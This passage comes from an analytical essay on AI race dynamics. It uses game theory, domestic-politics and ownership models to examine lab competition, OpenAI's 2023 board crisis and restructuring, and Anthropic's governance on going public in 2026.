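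Other critics accept only one of the claims. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre denied that military competition in AI amounts to an arms race, but still treated states as competitors that might rush unsafe systems into service. By contrast, Kahl and Mitre, as Abraham and colleagues cite them, see several races at once, run by different kinds of racer.

A model with unitary players can easily express the claim that there is no race, which in Roussel and colleagues' game means a small *W*. At parity with *σ* = 0.1, a state has no reason to race against a pausing rival if *W* is below about 0.39, even when a catastrophe does no harm beyond the loss of the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, among others, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and the speed at which rivals catch up gives this doubt some support. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*,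 reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

In the model, however, that figure has two opposing effects. A lead that vanishes within months is worth less, which lowers *W* and favours a pause. But a shrinking gap also brings the rivals closer to parity, where the leader's thresholds for pausing are higher. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, a leader facing a racing rival pauses once *C* exceeds 1.35 if the gap is 0.2, but at parity *C* must exceed 8.86. Fast catching-up therefore doesn't by itself show that the race is an illusion.

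The claim that there is no single racer is harder to represent in such a game, because changing *W* or *C* still leaves two players, each with one payoff. Evidence for this claim also doesn't show how valuable the prize is. Two countries can race or decline to race whether they are divided and entangled or perfectly united.

Critics also charge that companies promote the image of a race because they profit from it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2023 that talk of an arms race with China helps those companies resist regulation. Abiri makes the fullest case, and calls the resulting belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead the "Regulation Sacrifice". In its 2025 advice to the US government, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". That same year, the House of Representatives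 passed a ten-year ban on regulation of AI by US states, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but the ban did not become law. Abiri thinks such proposals persist because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story.

A company can profit from a claim that is true. OpenAI's interest in light regulation is a reason to check what it says about China, but it doesn't show whether those claims are true. The same caution applies to arguments for restraint, which labs might also gain from. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government action to slow AI would mainly protect the firms already in front. Abiri's own argument also relies on a race. It sets aside whether the metaphor is apt and concludes that each nation's sprint for advantage makes all of them less safe, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues found for hostile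 teams.

The charge counts more against the assumption of unity. Abraham and colleagues suppose that countries set priorities and their companies follow. If companies shape what a government believes about the prize and the danger, they also influence its priorities, and the state's payoffs partly reflect its companies' interests. This version can be tested, because companies that sincerely put the national contest first should accept costly measures that hold China back, such as limits on what they may sell there. Companies that use the contest for their own ends should cite China when they oppose rules that cost them money, but play the rivalry down when the rules restrict their exports.

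## What changes when the players are divided or connected

If companies help decide what a government wants, a race between two governments has more than two players. An analyst can include the other players in a model by giving each leader a legislature to satisfy, letting the owners of one lab profit from another, or placing many labs in a network. Any of these changes can switch the predicted outcome between a pause and a race, even if the technology and the prize stay the same.

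### Leaders who need approval at home

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, developed the standard model of a divided state from the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. At the summit, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to end price controls on American oil. Putnam found that a minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not get it through at home. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus, which his finance ministry and the banks opposed. He acted reluctant and "let himself be pushed". Putnam concluded that the deal needed both the foreign pressure and the domestic minorities, so a model that treats each country as having a single will would miss how the deal came about.

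In Putnam's two-level game, leaders first reach a tentative agreement with each other, and each then needs people at home to ratify it. Ratification may be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the US Senate, or an informal process in which people whose cooperation is needed accept or block the deal. Ratification does not require democracy. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. Putnam calls the set of all agreements that a side would ratify its "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

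Suppose two states are negotiating a pause in training the most powerful AI models, and both leaders want one. The first state's legislature will accept a pause of up to 5 months. The second state's legislature thinks a short pause is pointless and insists on at least 4 months. A pause of 4 to 5 months would pass in both. AI companies then lobby the first legislature until it will accept no more than 3 months. Now no pause would pass in both, although both leaders still want one and the danger to each country has not changed.

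If milder lobbying had lowered the first legislature's limit only to 4.2 months, a deal would still have been possible, but only for a pause of 4 to 4.2 months, which suits the side that wants a short pause. A small win-set is therefore a bargaining advantage until it becomes too small for any agreement. During the Panama Canal negotiations, American officials warned Panama several times that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. Leaders have a reason to exaggerate such limits, so a foreign government cannot easily tell a constrained leader from one who is bluffing.

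If the leaders sign for 4.5 months and the first legislature then refuses, the first state has broken its promise even though its leader did not want to. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. Voluntary defection, as in the prisoner's dilemma, is cheating by a player who gains from it. Inspections and penalties may deter cheating, but they do little to help a leader who cannot get the legislature's approval. Both kinds of defection can start a race. Roussel and colleagues' game leaves out such nested games, but in its middle range a state races if it expects its rival to race, and doubts about the rival's legislature may be enough to create that expectation.

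Arms treaties allow for some changes of mind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty as perhaps the closest precedent for a deal to limit AI. The paper notes that the treaty had a 15-year term and let either side withdraw at six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Six months is longer than the whole pause in the example, so a pause that short would need either a much shorter notice period or no right to withdraw.

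Division at home can also make a deal easier. Suppose legislators can choose a pause verified by inspectors, a pause verified by chip monitoring, or no pause. With Putnam's numbers, suppose 45 per cent rank inspectors first, then no pause, then monitoring. Another 45 per cent rank monitoring first, then no pause, then inspectors. The remaining 10 per cent rank monitoring first, then inspectors, then no pause. Either version of the pause would beat no pause by 55 to 45, so the other state could offer either one. If 90 per cent held the first view and 10 per cent the third, only the version with inspectors would pass.

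A leader can block an agreement even when win-sets overlap. Putnam cites evidence that about 80 per cent of the Senate and the public in 1919 supported the Versailles Treaty with reservations that Britain and France could accept. President Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations, and the treaty failed.

### Labs with shared owners

Ownership can connect two labs without adding another player to the game. Suppose that each lab chooses whether to pause or race, with these payoffs:

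| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | Lab 3, rival 3 | Lab 0, rival 5 |
| Lab races | Lab 5, rival 0 | Lab 1, rival 1 |

Suppose each lab maximises its own payoff plus *k* times its rival's. This is the earlier formula *x* − *ry* with the sign reversed, so a lab with a positive *k* gains when its rival does well. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3 + 3*k* and racing is worth 5, so pausing is better when *k* is above 2/3. If the rival races, pausing is worth 5*k* and racing is worth 1 + *k*, so pausing is better when *k* is above 1/4.

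When *k* is below 1/4, each lab does best by racing, whatever its rival does. When *k* is above 2/3, each does best by pausing. Between those values, each lab does best by doing the opposite of its rival. At *k* = 0.5, for example, if the rival pauses, a lab gets 5 from racing and 4.5 from pausing, but if the rival races, it gets 1.5 from racing and 2.5 from pausing. A moderate tie therefore tends to produce one lab that races and one that pauses, and a lab gains by convincing the other that it will race regardless. Having only one racer may not make anyone safer, because in Abraham and colleagues' model one reckless country does as much harm as two.

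The value of *k* depends on who owns the shares. *Common-Ownership Versus Cross-Ownership* (Huse, 2024) distinguishes cross-ownership, in which one firm holds shares in its rival, from common ownership, in which an outside investor holds shares in both. Under cross-ownership, the lab receives part of its rival's profit. A lab that owns 20 per cent of its rival has a *k* of 0.2 and still races. With 30 per cent, it does better to pause if its rival races, because its share of the rival's win is worth 1.5 and racing is worth 1.3. If the rival owns no shares in the lab, the rival always races, so the lab with the 30 per cent stake pauses.

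Under common ownership, the rival's profits go to the investor, not to the lab. The investor's stake therefore gives the lab a reason to care about its rival only if the investor has some control over the lab's decisions, for instance through votes, board seats or executives' pay. Economists commonly use a model by O'Brien and Salop (2000), in which a firm maximises a weighted average of its shareholders' total profits from all their holdings. In this model, *k*, the weight the lab puts on its rival's profits relative to its own, is the sum of each shareholder's control over the lab multiplied by their stake in the rival, divided by the same sum using stakes in the lab.

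For example, an investor might own 20 per cent of each of two rival labs, while the first lab's other shareholders own nothing in the second.

| Other 80 per cent of the first lab | Who controls it | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| One founder | The founder | 0 |
| One founder | Both, in proportion to their shares | 0.06 |
| One founder | The investor | 1 |
| 800 holders with 0.1 per cent each | All, in proportion to their shares | 0.98 |

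The investor holds the same stake in every row, but the lab always races in the first two rows and always pauses in the last two. The last result is hard to believe, since the small holders could outvote the investor four to one if they acted together. *A Nash in Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition* treats a firm with a majority owner as a simple case, because it is natural to assume the firm serves that owner's whole portfolio. But most large firms have several minority shareholders with different holdings, and the right model for such firms is unclear.

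Owners can also change their stakes. *Endogenous Choice of Stakes Under Common Ownership* (Hemphill and Kahan, 2023) models two competing firms and shows that an investor with equal stakes in both values an extra share more than small shareholders do. A large owner of only one firm also has reason to buy, because the two owners want the firm to pursue different goals. Hemphill and Kahan stress that influence over one firm does not bring influence over the other. If the investor in the example controls only the first lab, that lab pauses while its rival races, and the founder's 80 per cent is worth nothing. The weight *k* may therefore depend on a fight for control inside the lab, in which case the lab is not a unitary actor.

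Suppliers can also gain influence over their customers by holding shares in them. Hunold and Schluetter argue that a firm takes an influential corporate shareholder's objectives into account, even when one sells to the other. This matters for AI because large technology companies hold stakes in labs that are also their customers.

A lab with a positive *k* violates the assumption of self-regard, even though its owners may all be entirely selfish. Its restraint would protect the public only where doing so also protects its owners' portfolios. The same tie can also hurt customers. Huse cites studies in which links between competitors raise prices and reduce output.

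### Many labs in a network

Some labs compete in many markets and others in only a few. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) presents an early model of such differences, with up to about 1,000 developers in a network. Each developer's strategy is either always safe or always unsafe. Developers race against each of their neighbours, add up their winnings, and tend to copy the strategies of neighbours who have earned more. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* they lose everything.

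In a short race where every developer competes with every other and the final prize matters much more than income along the way, unsafe conduct spreads against the common interest if *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, this range is 33 to 78 per cent. Below it, the extra speed is worth the risk even if everyone is unsafe. Above it, the risk is high enough for safe conduct to spread without regulation.

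Giving every developer the same small number of neighbours hardly changed these results. In short races, unsafe conduct became much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few. The well-connected developers also tended to be safer, and making some of them permanently safe led many others to become safe. In long races, where income earned during the race matters more, the best-connected developers favoured risk. Yet making one of them permanently safe usually made the whole population safe, even where some risk-taking would have been better for everyone.

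These results depend on how a developer's connections affect its winnings. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's winnings by its number of connections, most of the benefit of unequal networks disappeared. A lab that sells in ten markets may earn more than a lab that sells in one, but it also has ten sets of customers to serve. The advanced AI industry also has only a handful of leading labs, so a result about one developer in a thousand is weak evidence of what would happen if one of those labs slowed down.

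In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later tested how people behave in such races by pairing volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate pay, but increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent nor players' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose unsafe development.

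Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. This was the most robust pattern in the data, although it came from exploratory analysis. The effect in the paper's title is less secure. Being ahead made unsafe choices less likely when both players had just been safe, but this was significant in only one of the two fullest statistical models (*p* = 0.048, against *p* = 0.113 in the other). The players also did not respond to the risk as a payoff-maximising model would suggest, and adding factions to such a model would not have fixed this, because each player was a single person.

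*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models mostly assume winner-takes-all races and neglect the social setting. It suggests that arrangements such as shared safety tests among labs, or a promise to distribute extraordinary AI profits widely, could favour cooperation.

### States that race through companies

Role-playing games can put states and companies in the same contest without reducing their choices to a formula. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, teams choose up to two policy actions and divide their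 research effort among AI projects. They commit to their moves before seeing the other teams' moves, and can keep some secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice.

In most games, the states competed through companies by funding them, buying from them or partnering with them. In a large minority of games, the states competed directly, which often required them to take over companies. The Chinese government and company teams often planned their moves together without being told to. American companies were more likely to bargain with their government or act without its knowledge, and some agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policies. A single-actor model would therefore have described the Chinese side better than the American side.

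No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, somebody usually defected. Facilitators also rolled dice to decide American elections, which could bring in a president who abandoned earlier commitments.

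These patterns partly reflect the people and rules behind the game. The three facilitators helped to design it, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the study. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, so the behaviour of the Chinese teams mainly shows what such people expect of China. The rules also added checks for opposition in Congress or the courts, which made it harder for the American government to nationalise a company. Players did not risk their careers or countries if a simulated AI went wrong, as real decision-makers might. The games are a good source of hypotheses about how states use companies, but they cannot show how often real states would do the same.

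Using language models as players brings other problems. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had them play races with two to five companies. Some models could recite the rules but made mistakes tracking the state of the race or calculating payoffs, and their choices could change when the same game was presented differently. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models, so the results don't show whether a more crowded race is more dangerous.

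### The cost of more players

Defenders of the single-actor model reply that every added player makes a theory less clear and harder to test. After the pause talks, an analyst can say that the legislature's limit must have been 3 months if they failed, or 5 if they succeeded. Even participants find win-sets hard to observe. The negotiators at Bonn, for example, usually misjudged politics in the other countries. The weight *k* can be anything from 0 to 1 for the same stake. Allison's warning about explanations built after the event therefore applies to these models too.

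Putnam accepts part of this objection. An agreement on farm trade with the European Community could require approval from its Council of Ministers, then from each member government, and then from the parties in each coalition. At some point, he writes, the complexity of further dividing the players outweighs the advantages. Experience with Intelligence Rising supports him. When the designers tried extra teams in early versions, teams that neither did advanced AI research nor had direct authority over it could do little and rarely changed the outcome.

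The objection is weaker when the added player can block a decision and there is evidence of its preferences. Historians can check a two-level account once archives open, as Milne did in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (2011), a challenge to Putnam's theory. Putnam also proposed a test that needs no archives. If a state is a single actor, a negotiator should offer whatever is worth most to the country as a whole, but if it is divided, it can be better to offer something less valuable that persuades the few legislators whose votes will decide ratification.

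New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, may contain a concession of this kind. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the chief American negotiator suggested that the treaty provides for sharing missile-test data because senators mistakenly thought the data would help with verification. A well-informed single actor would have had little reason to ask for the data. One negotiator's explanation is weak evidence, but researchers could look for similar clauses in other treaties.

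## OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023 and its aftermath

Outsiders rarely learn what the people inside an AI lab want, but a lawsuit has made some of this public for OpenAI. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and several people who took part in the dismissal testified.

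No court has decided whose account is right. In May, the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). Musk then announced an appeal (The Decoder, 2026). The witnesses also had their own interests. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, Calcalist reported, and he had said in an earlier deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

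### A board with no duty to make money

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. It had created the subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital, and Microsoft had since invested heavily in it. According to press reports at the time, investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. A single profit-seeker in this position would probably have kept the chief executive who had attracted the money. If it had lost faith in him, it would have found a permanent successor, reassured Microsoft and the staff, and waited for the share sale to close.

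Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains that OpenAI's directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. The board's basic responsibility was to advance OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and to preserve the principles of its Charter.

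The announcement gave one reason for the decision, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which hindered its work. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that there was no single cause. She described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026).

### From Friday to Tuesday

The board had six members: Altman, Sutskever, chair Greg Brockman, and the independent directors Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and got one after several directors left in quick succession. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives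 against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The vote to dismiss Altman was 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

The board made Murati interim chief executive. O'Brien (2023) reported that Microsoft said the same day that it remained committed to her and her team. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman but wanted to keep as an employee, resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) listed three more departures, including the director of research.

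Executives then told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that allowing this would be inconsistent with the company's mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that allowing it would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also talked to the leaders of Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea. He testified that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, and that the talks ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner publicly disputed his account, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the proposal.

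*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Murati pressed for Altman's return while she was in charge. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who soon threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence against Altman. That evening Altman decided to join Microsoft, which also offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff. By the end of Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned.

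The board gave in on Tuesday. Altman wrote that he would return "with the new board and w satya's support", in a statement published with Nadella's (2023) *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*. D'Angelo stayed on the board. According to Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, Toner and McCauley left the board, Sutskever lost his seat, and Altman faced an internal investigation.

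| Day | Who had formal authority over OpenAI | Who else could affect what it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 | The four directors, with Murati as chief executive | Senior researchers, who began to resign |
| Saturday 18 | The same | Executives who wanted Altman back; Anthropic's leaders |
| Sunday 19 | The four directors, who replaced Murati with Shear | Microsoft, which hired Altman |
| Monday 20 | The four directors and Shear | Over 90 per cent of the staff, who threatened to leave |
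| Tuesday 21 | The four directors, until they agreed to a new board | Altman, the staff and Microsoft |

Until the settlement, "OpenAI" legally meant the four directors. By Monday, however, very few people in the organisation they controlled were willing to work for them. OpenAI's own use of its name hides such differences. In a court filing in the Musk case, OpenAI (2025) used the name for the nonprofit and two companies together, and said that OpenAI had always had "one mission".

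### Why Microsoft's offer mattered

An employee who resigns alone gives up colleagues, valuable shares and access to the company's models, and hardly hurts the employer. Microsoft's offer made a mass resignation much more plausible because everyone could move together. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could expect to continue similar work there. The board could therefore no longer assume that most employees would calm down and stay.

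Nadella testified that within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff, and that it put the possible cost at nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reported. Part of the aim was to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. Nadella also called the board's handling of the crisis "amateur city".

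The single-actor model describes Microsoft well in these five days. It backed Murati on Friday and Altman by Sunday, but either choice would protect its investment and its access to the technology. The model is less accurate for OpenAI, mostly because OpenAI was not closed. Its staff and much of its know-how could move to Microsoft, which was its investor, supplier and customer.

GeekWire describes a text thread in which Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed candidates for OpenAI's new board with Altman. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. The messages show that Microsoft had a voice in the choice, but not that its objections decided the outcome.

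### A profit-seeker, a charter or a coalition

If OpenAI was a single profit-seeker, Altman's return is easy to explain, since losing nearly all the staff would have made the company almost worthless. His dismissal is harder to explain, even as a mistake. Sutskever did testify that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. But a profit-seeker that had misjudged the staff would have tried to limit the damage as soon as executives warned of collapse. The directors instead appointed another interim chief executive and discussed giving control of the company to a rival.

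Perhaps the board was following OpenAI's Charter, which would explain why the threat to the company's value did not stop the directors at first, and would make the merger talks less strange. According to Time, Amodei wrote most of the Charter while he worked at OpenAI. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and will help it instead. Anthropic was not obviously that close in 2023, but a board that took the promise seriously might still have been unusually willing to join a rival. The talks are harder to explain if the board wanted to beat its rivals, with the payoff *x* − *ry*, because it would then have been unusually reluctant to join one.

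The Charter explanation has two weaknesses. First, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had caused the dismissal. Second, people on both sides appealed to the mission. Toner thought that letting the company collapse could be consistent with it. Sutskever, who had voted with her, testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which this was true, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no. If people with the same goal can disagree about whether their organisation should exist, the goal does not give them one consistent set of preferences.

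The third possibility is that OpenAI was a coalition, as Cyert and March thought all firms were. This best explains the timing. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, which reduced the board from nine members to six, so four votes were now enough for a majority. OpenAI's interests, if it had any as a whole, had not changed much since the start of the year, but Altman's four opponents could now win a vote.

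It also explains Murati's conduct better than the other two accounts do. She supplied most of the evidence against Altman, replaced him, and then worked for his return. She still had complaints in 2026. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reported her testimony that he had been "creating chaos" and had told different people opposite things. Someone can think a chief executive is dishonest and also that the company will fall apart without him. Sutskever gave a similar reason for changing sides, calling his support for reinstatement "a Hail Mary" to save OpenAI from the instability that followed the firing.

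The coalition account can be made to fit any outcome, a fault that Allison warned about. If the staff had accepted the board's decision, an analyst could have said that the board was the strongest faction. To be useful, the account has to predict something beyond the outcome it explains, for example, that a lab's staff will have much less power over its board when no other employer can hire them all at once.

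It is also unclear why the employees signed the letter. The company's collapse would have ended the share sale, so self-interest is an obvious motive, but people who believed in the mission and trusted Altman had reason to sign too. Their threat to leave is consistent with either motive. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate suggests that it expected to compensate people for the shares they would lose, so leaving might not have cost them much.

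### What the nonprofit kept

The crisis left open whether a nonprofit should control such a valuable company. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit with shares. Investors had reason to want this. If OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years, the $6.6 billion it raised in October 2024 would turn into debt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware also had to approve the change. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control.

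OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft has 27 per cent, according to GeekWire, which leaves 47 per cent for employees and other investors. Microsoft also gained rights to technology that OpenAI develops after reaching AGI, which its early contracts had excluded. OpenAI removed the cap on Microsoft's returns as well.

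Stokel-Walker reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, so its control does not depend on its 26 per cent stake. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Michael Dorff, a law professor, had told Engadget in May that special rights to choose the board would be more stable than a majority of ordinary shares, which new share issues can dilute.

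The restructuring looks like a bargain between parties that could each block something. Investors got conventional shares, Microsoft got better terms, and the attorneys general kept the nonprofit in charge. The attorneys general played much the same role as the legislators in Putnam's two-level games, because OpenAI and its investors could agree on a plan but could not carry it out without them.

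Formal control may still mean little in practice. Whitehead notes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that the boards of the Foundation and the company overlap heavily, and that many of their members joined after Altman's reinstatement. Most of the people who could dismiss him therefore owe their seats to a process that began with his return. Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

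The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity, $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If delaying a dangerous model cut the value of the shares by 10 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times the roughly $41 million it gave in grants in 2025. Even directors who cared only about charity might therefore hesitate to stop a release, and an outsider could wrongly conclude that they were interested only in profit.

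### Did commercial pressure win?

Defenders of the single-actor model can accept that OpenAI was divided in November 2023 and argue that it stopped being divided afterwards. Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with shares forced the board to reverse itself, and the new directors had seen what happens to a board that ignores investors. This resembles the selection argument of Waltz and Friedman, except that here the directors were replaced and the firm survived. An analyst who had treated OpenAI as an ordinary competitor since then would have been right much of the time.

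Several later events fit this reading. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with him, also left, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic. These departures may also have made OpenAI more united, because people who disagreed with its direction were gone. In July 2026 OpenAI added the chief executives of Nubank and Bank of New York Mellon to its board ahead of a possible stock market listing, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reported.

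The restructuring is the best evidence against treating OpenAI as a profit-seeker that can do as it likes. Such a company would have completed the 2024 plan, as OpenAI tried to do. Adding the two attorneys general as players fixes the model, which then predicts that OpenAI will follow its commercial interest except where state officials or the Foundation can stop it. A good test would be a profitable AI model that Altman wants to release and the safety committee wants to hold back. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or a delegate first decides whether an AI model is safe enough, so the committee would have to overrule the company openly. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well such companies are governed, because the companies don't have to publish much.

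### Anthropic's trust and its founders

During the crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to Time. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation whose directors had duties to shareholders, and it had a Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of the directors. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee.

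Anthropic described a more elaborate arrangement when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Its trust has room for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it elects and removes four of the seven directors. Seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can decide. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote them with the remaining 49.9 per cent.

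| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Body that is meant to protect the mission | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Company directors it can appoint and remove | All | Four of seven |
| Its financial stake in the company | 26 per cent of the shares | None |
| Founders' special voting power | None through the Foundation | 50.1 per cent on most shareholder matters |
| Main doubt about its independence | Many of its directors also sit on the company's board | The founders helped choose the first trustees |

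Israel's assurance looks too strong. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei. But the trust chooses a majority of the board, and a company's board can normally dismiss its chief executive. Four directors would be enough, as they were at OpenAI in 2023. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised Anthropic on the trust, told TheWrap in December 2023 that a similar crisis could happen at Anthropic.

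Anthropic's founders would have more formal power to resist than Altman had. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they can overrule the trust together with employees, who hold a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. Anthropic's staff would therefore have a legal role in such a dispute, whereas OpenAI's staff could influence theirs only by threatening to leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, also sits on the board committee that handles nominations.

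The founders' control can end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if the company that holds the founders' special share has fewer than three of them left in it for 90 days in a row. After the transition, Anthropic cancels that share and the employees' special shares without payment. The trust would then face much less opposition.

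The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic has told investors in a filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and that its founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. Neither fact shows that the company will give up profit for safety. The warning protects Anthropic from lawsuits whatever it decides, and founders who want to give away as much as possible have a reason to make the shares more valuable. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that the trust, the founders and other shareholders may want different things.

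For now, treating Anthropic as one actor is more reasonable than it was for OpenAI in 2023, because Anthropic's seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI and their votes decide most shareholder matters. Doing so would become risky if the founders split four to three, or if the trust's directors opposed them over a particular model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring Anthropic to let its board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

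## The US government's two disputes with Anthropic in 2026

The US government can sometimes overrule Anthropic's board, whoever controls it, and in 2026 the government tried to do so twice. In February the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of its AI model, Claude, and punished the company when it refused. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company withdrew them from everyone within five hours. Both disputes involved the same administration and the same lab, but the administration acted much more like a single actor in June than in the spring.

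### Two limits in a Pentagon contract

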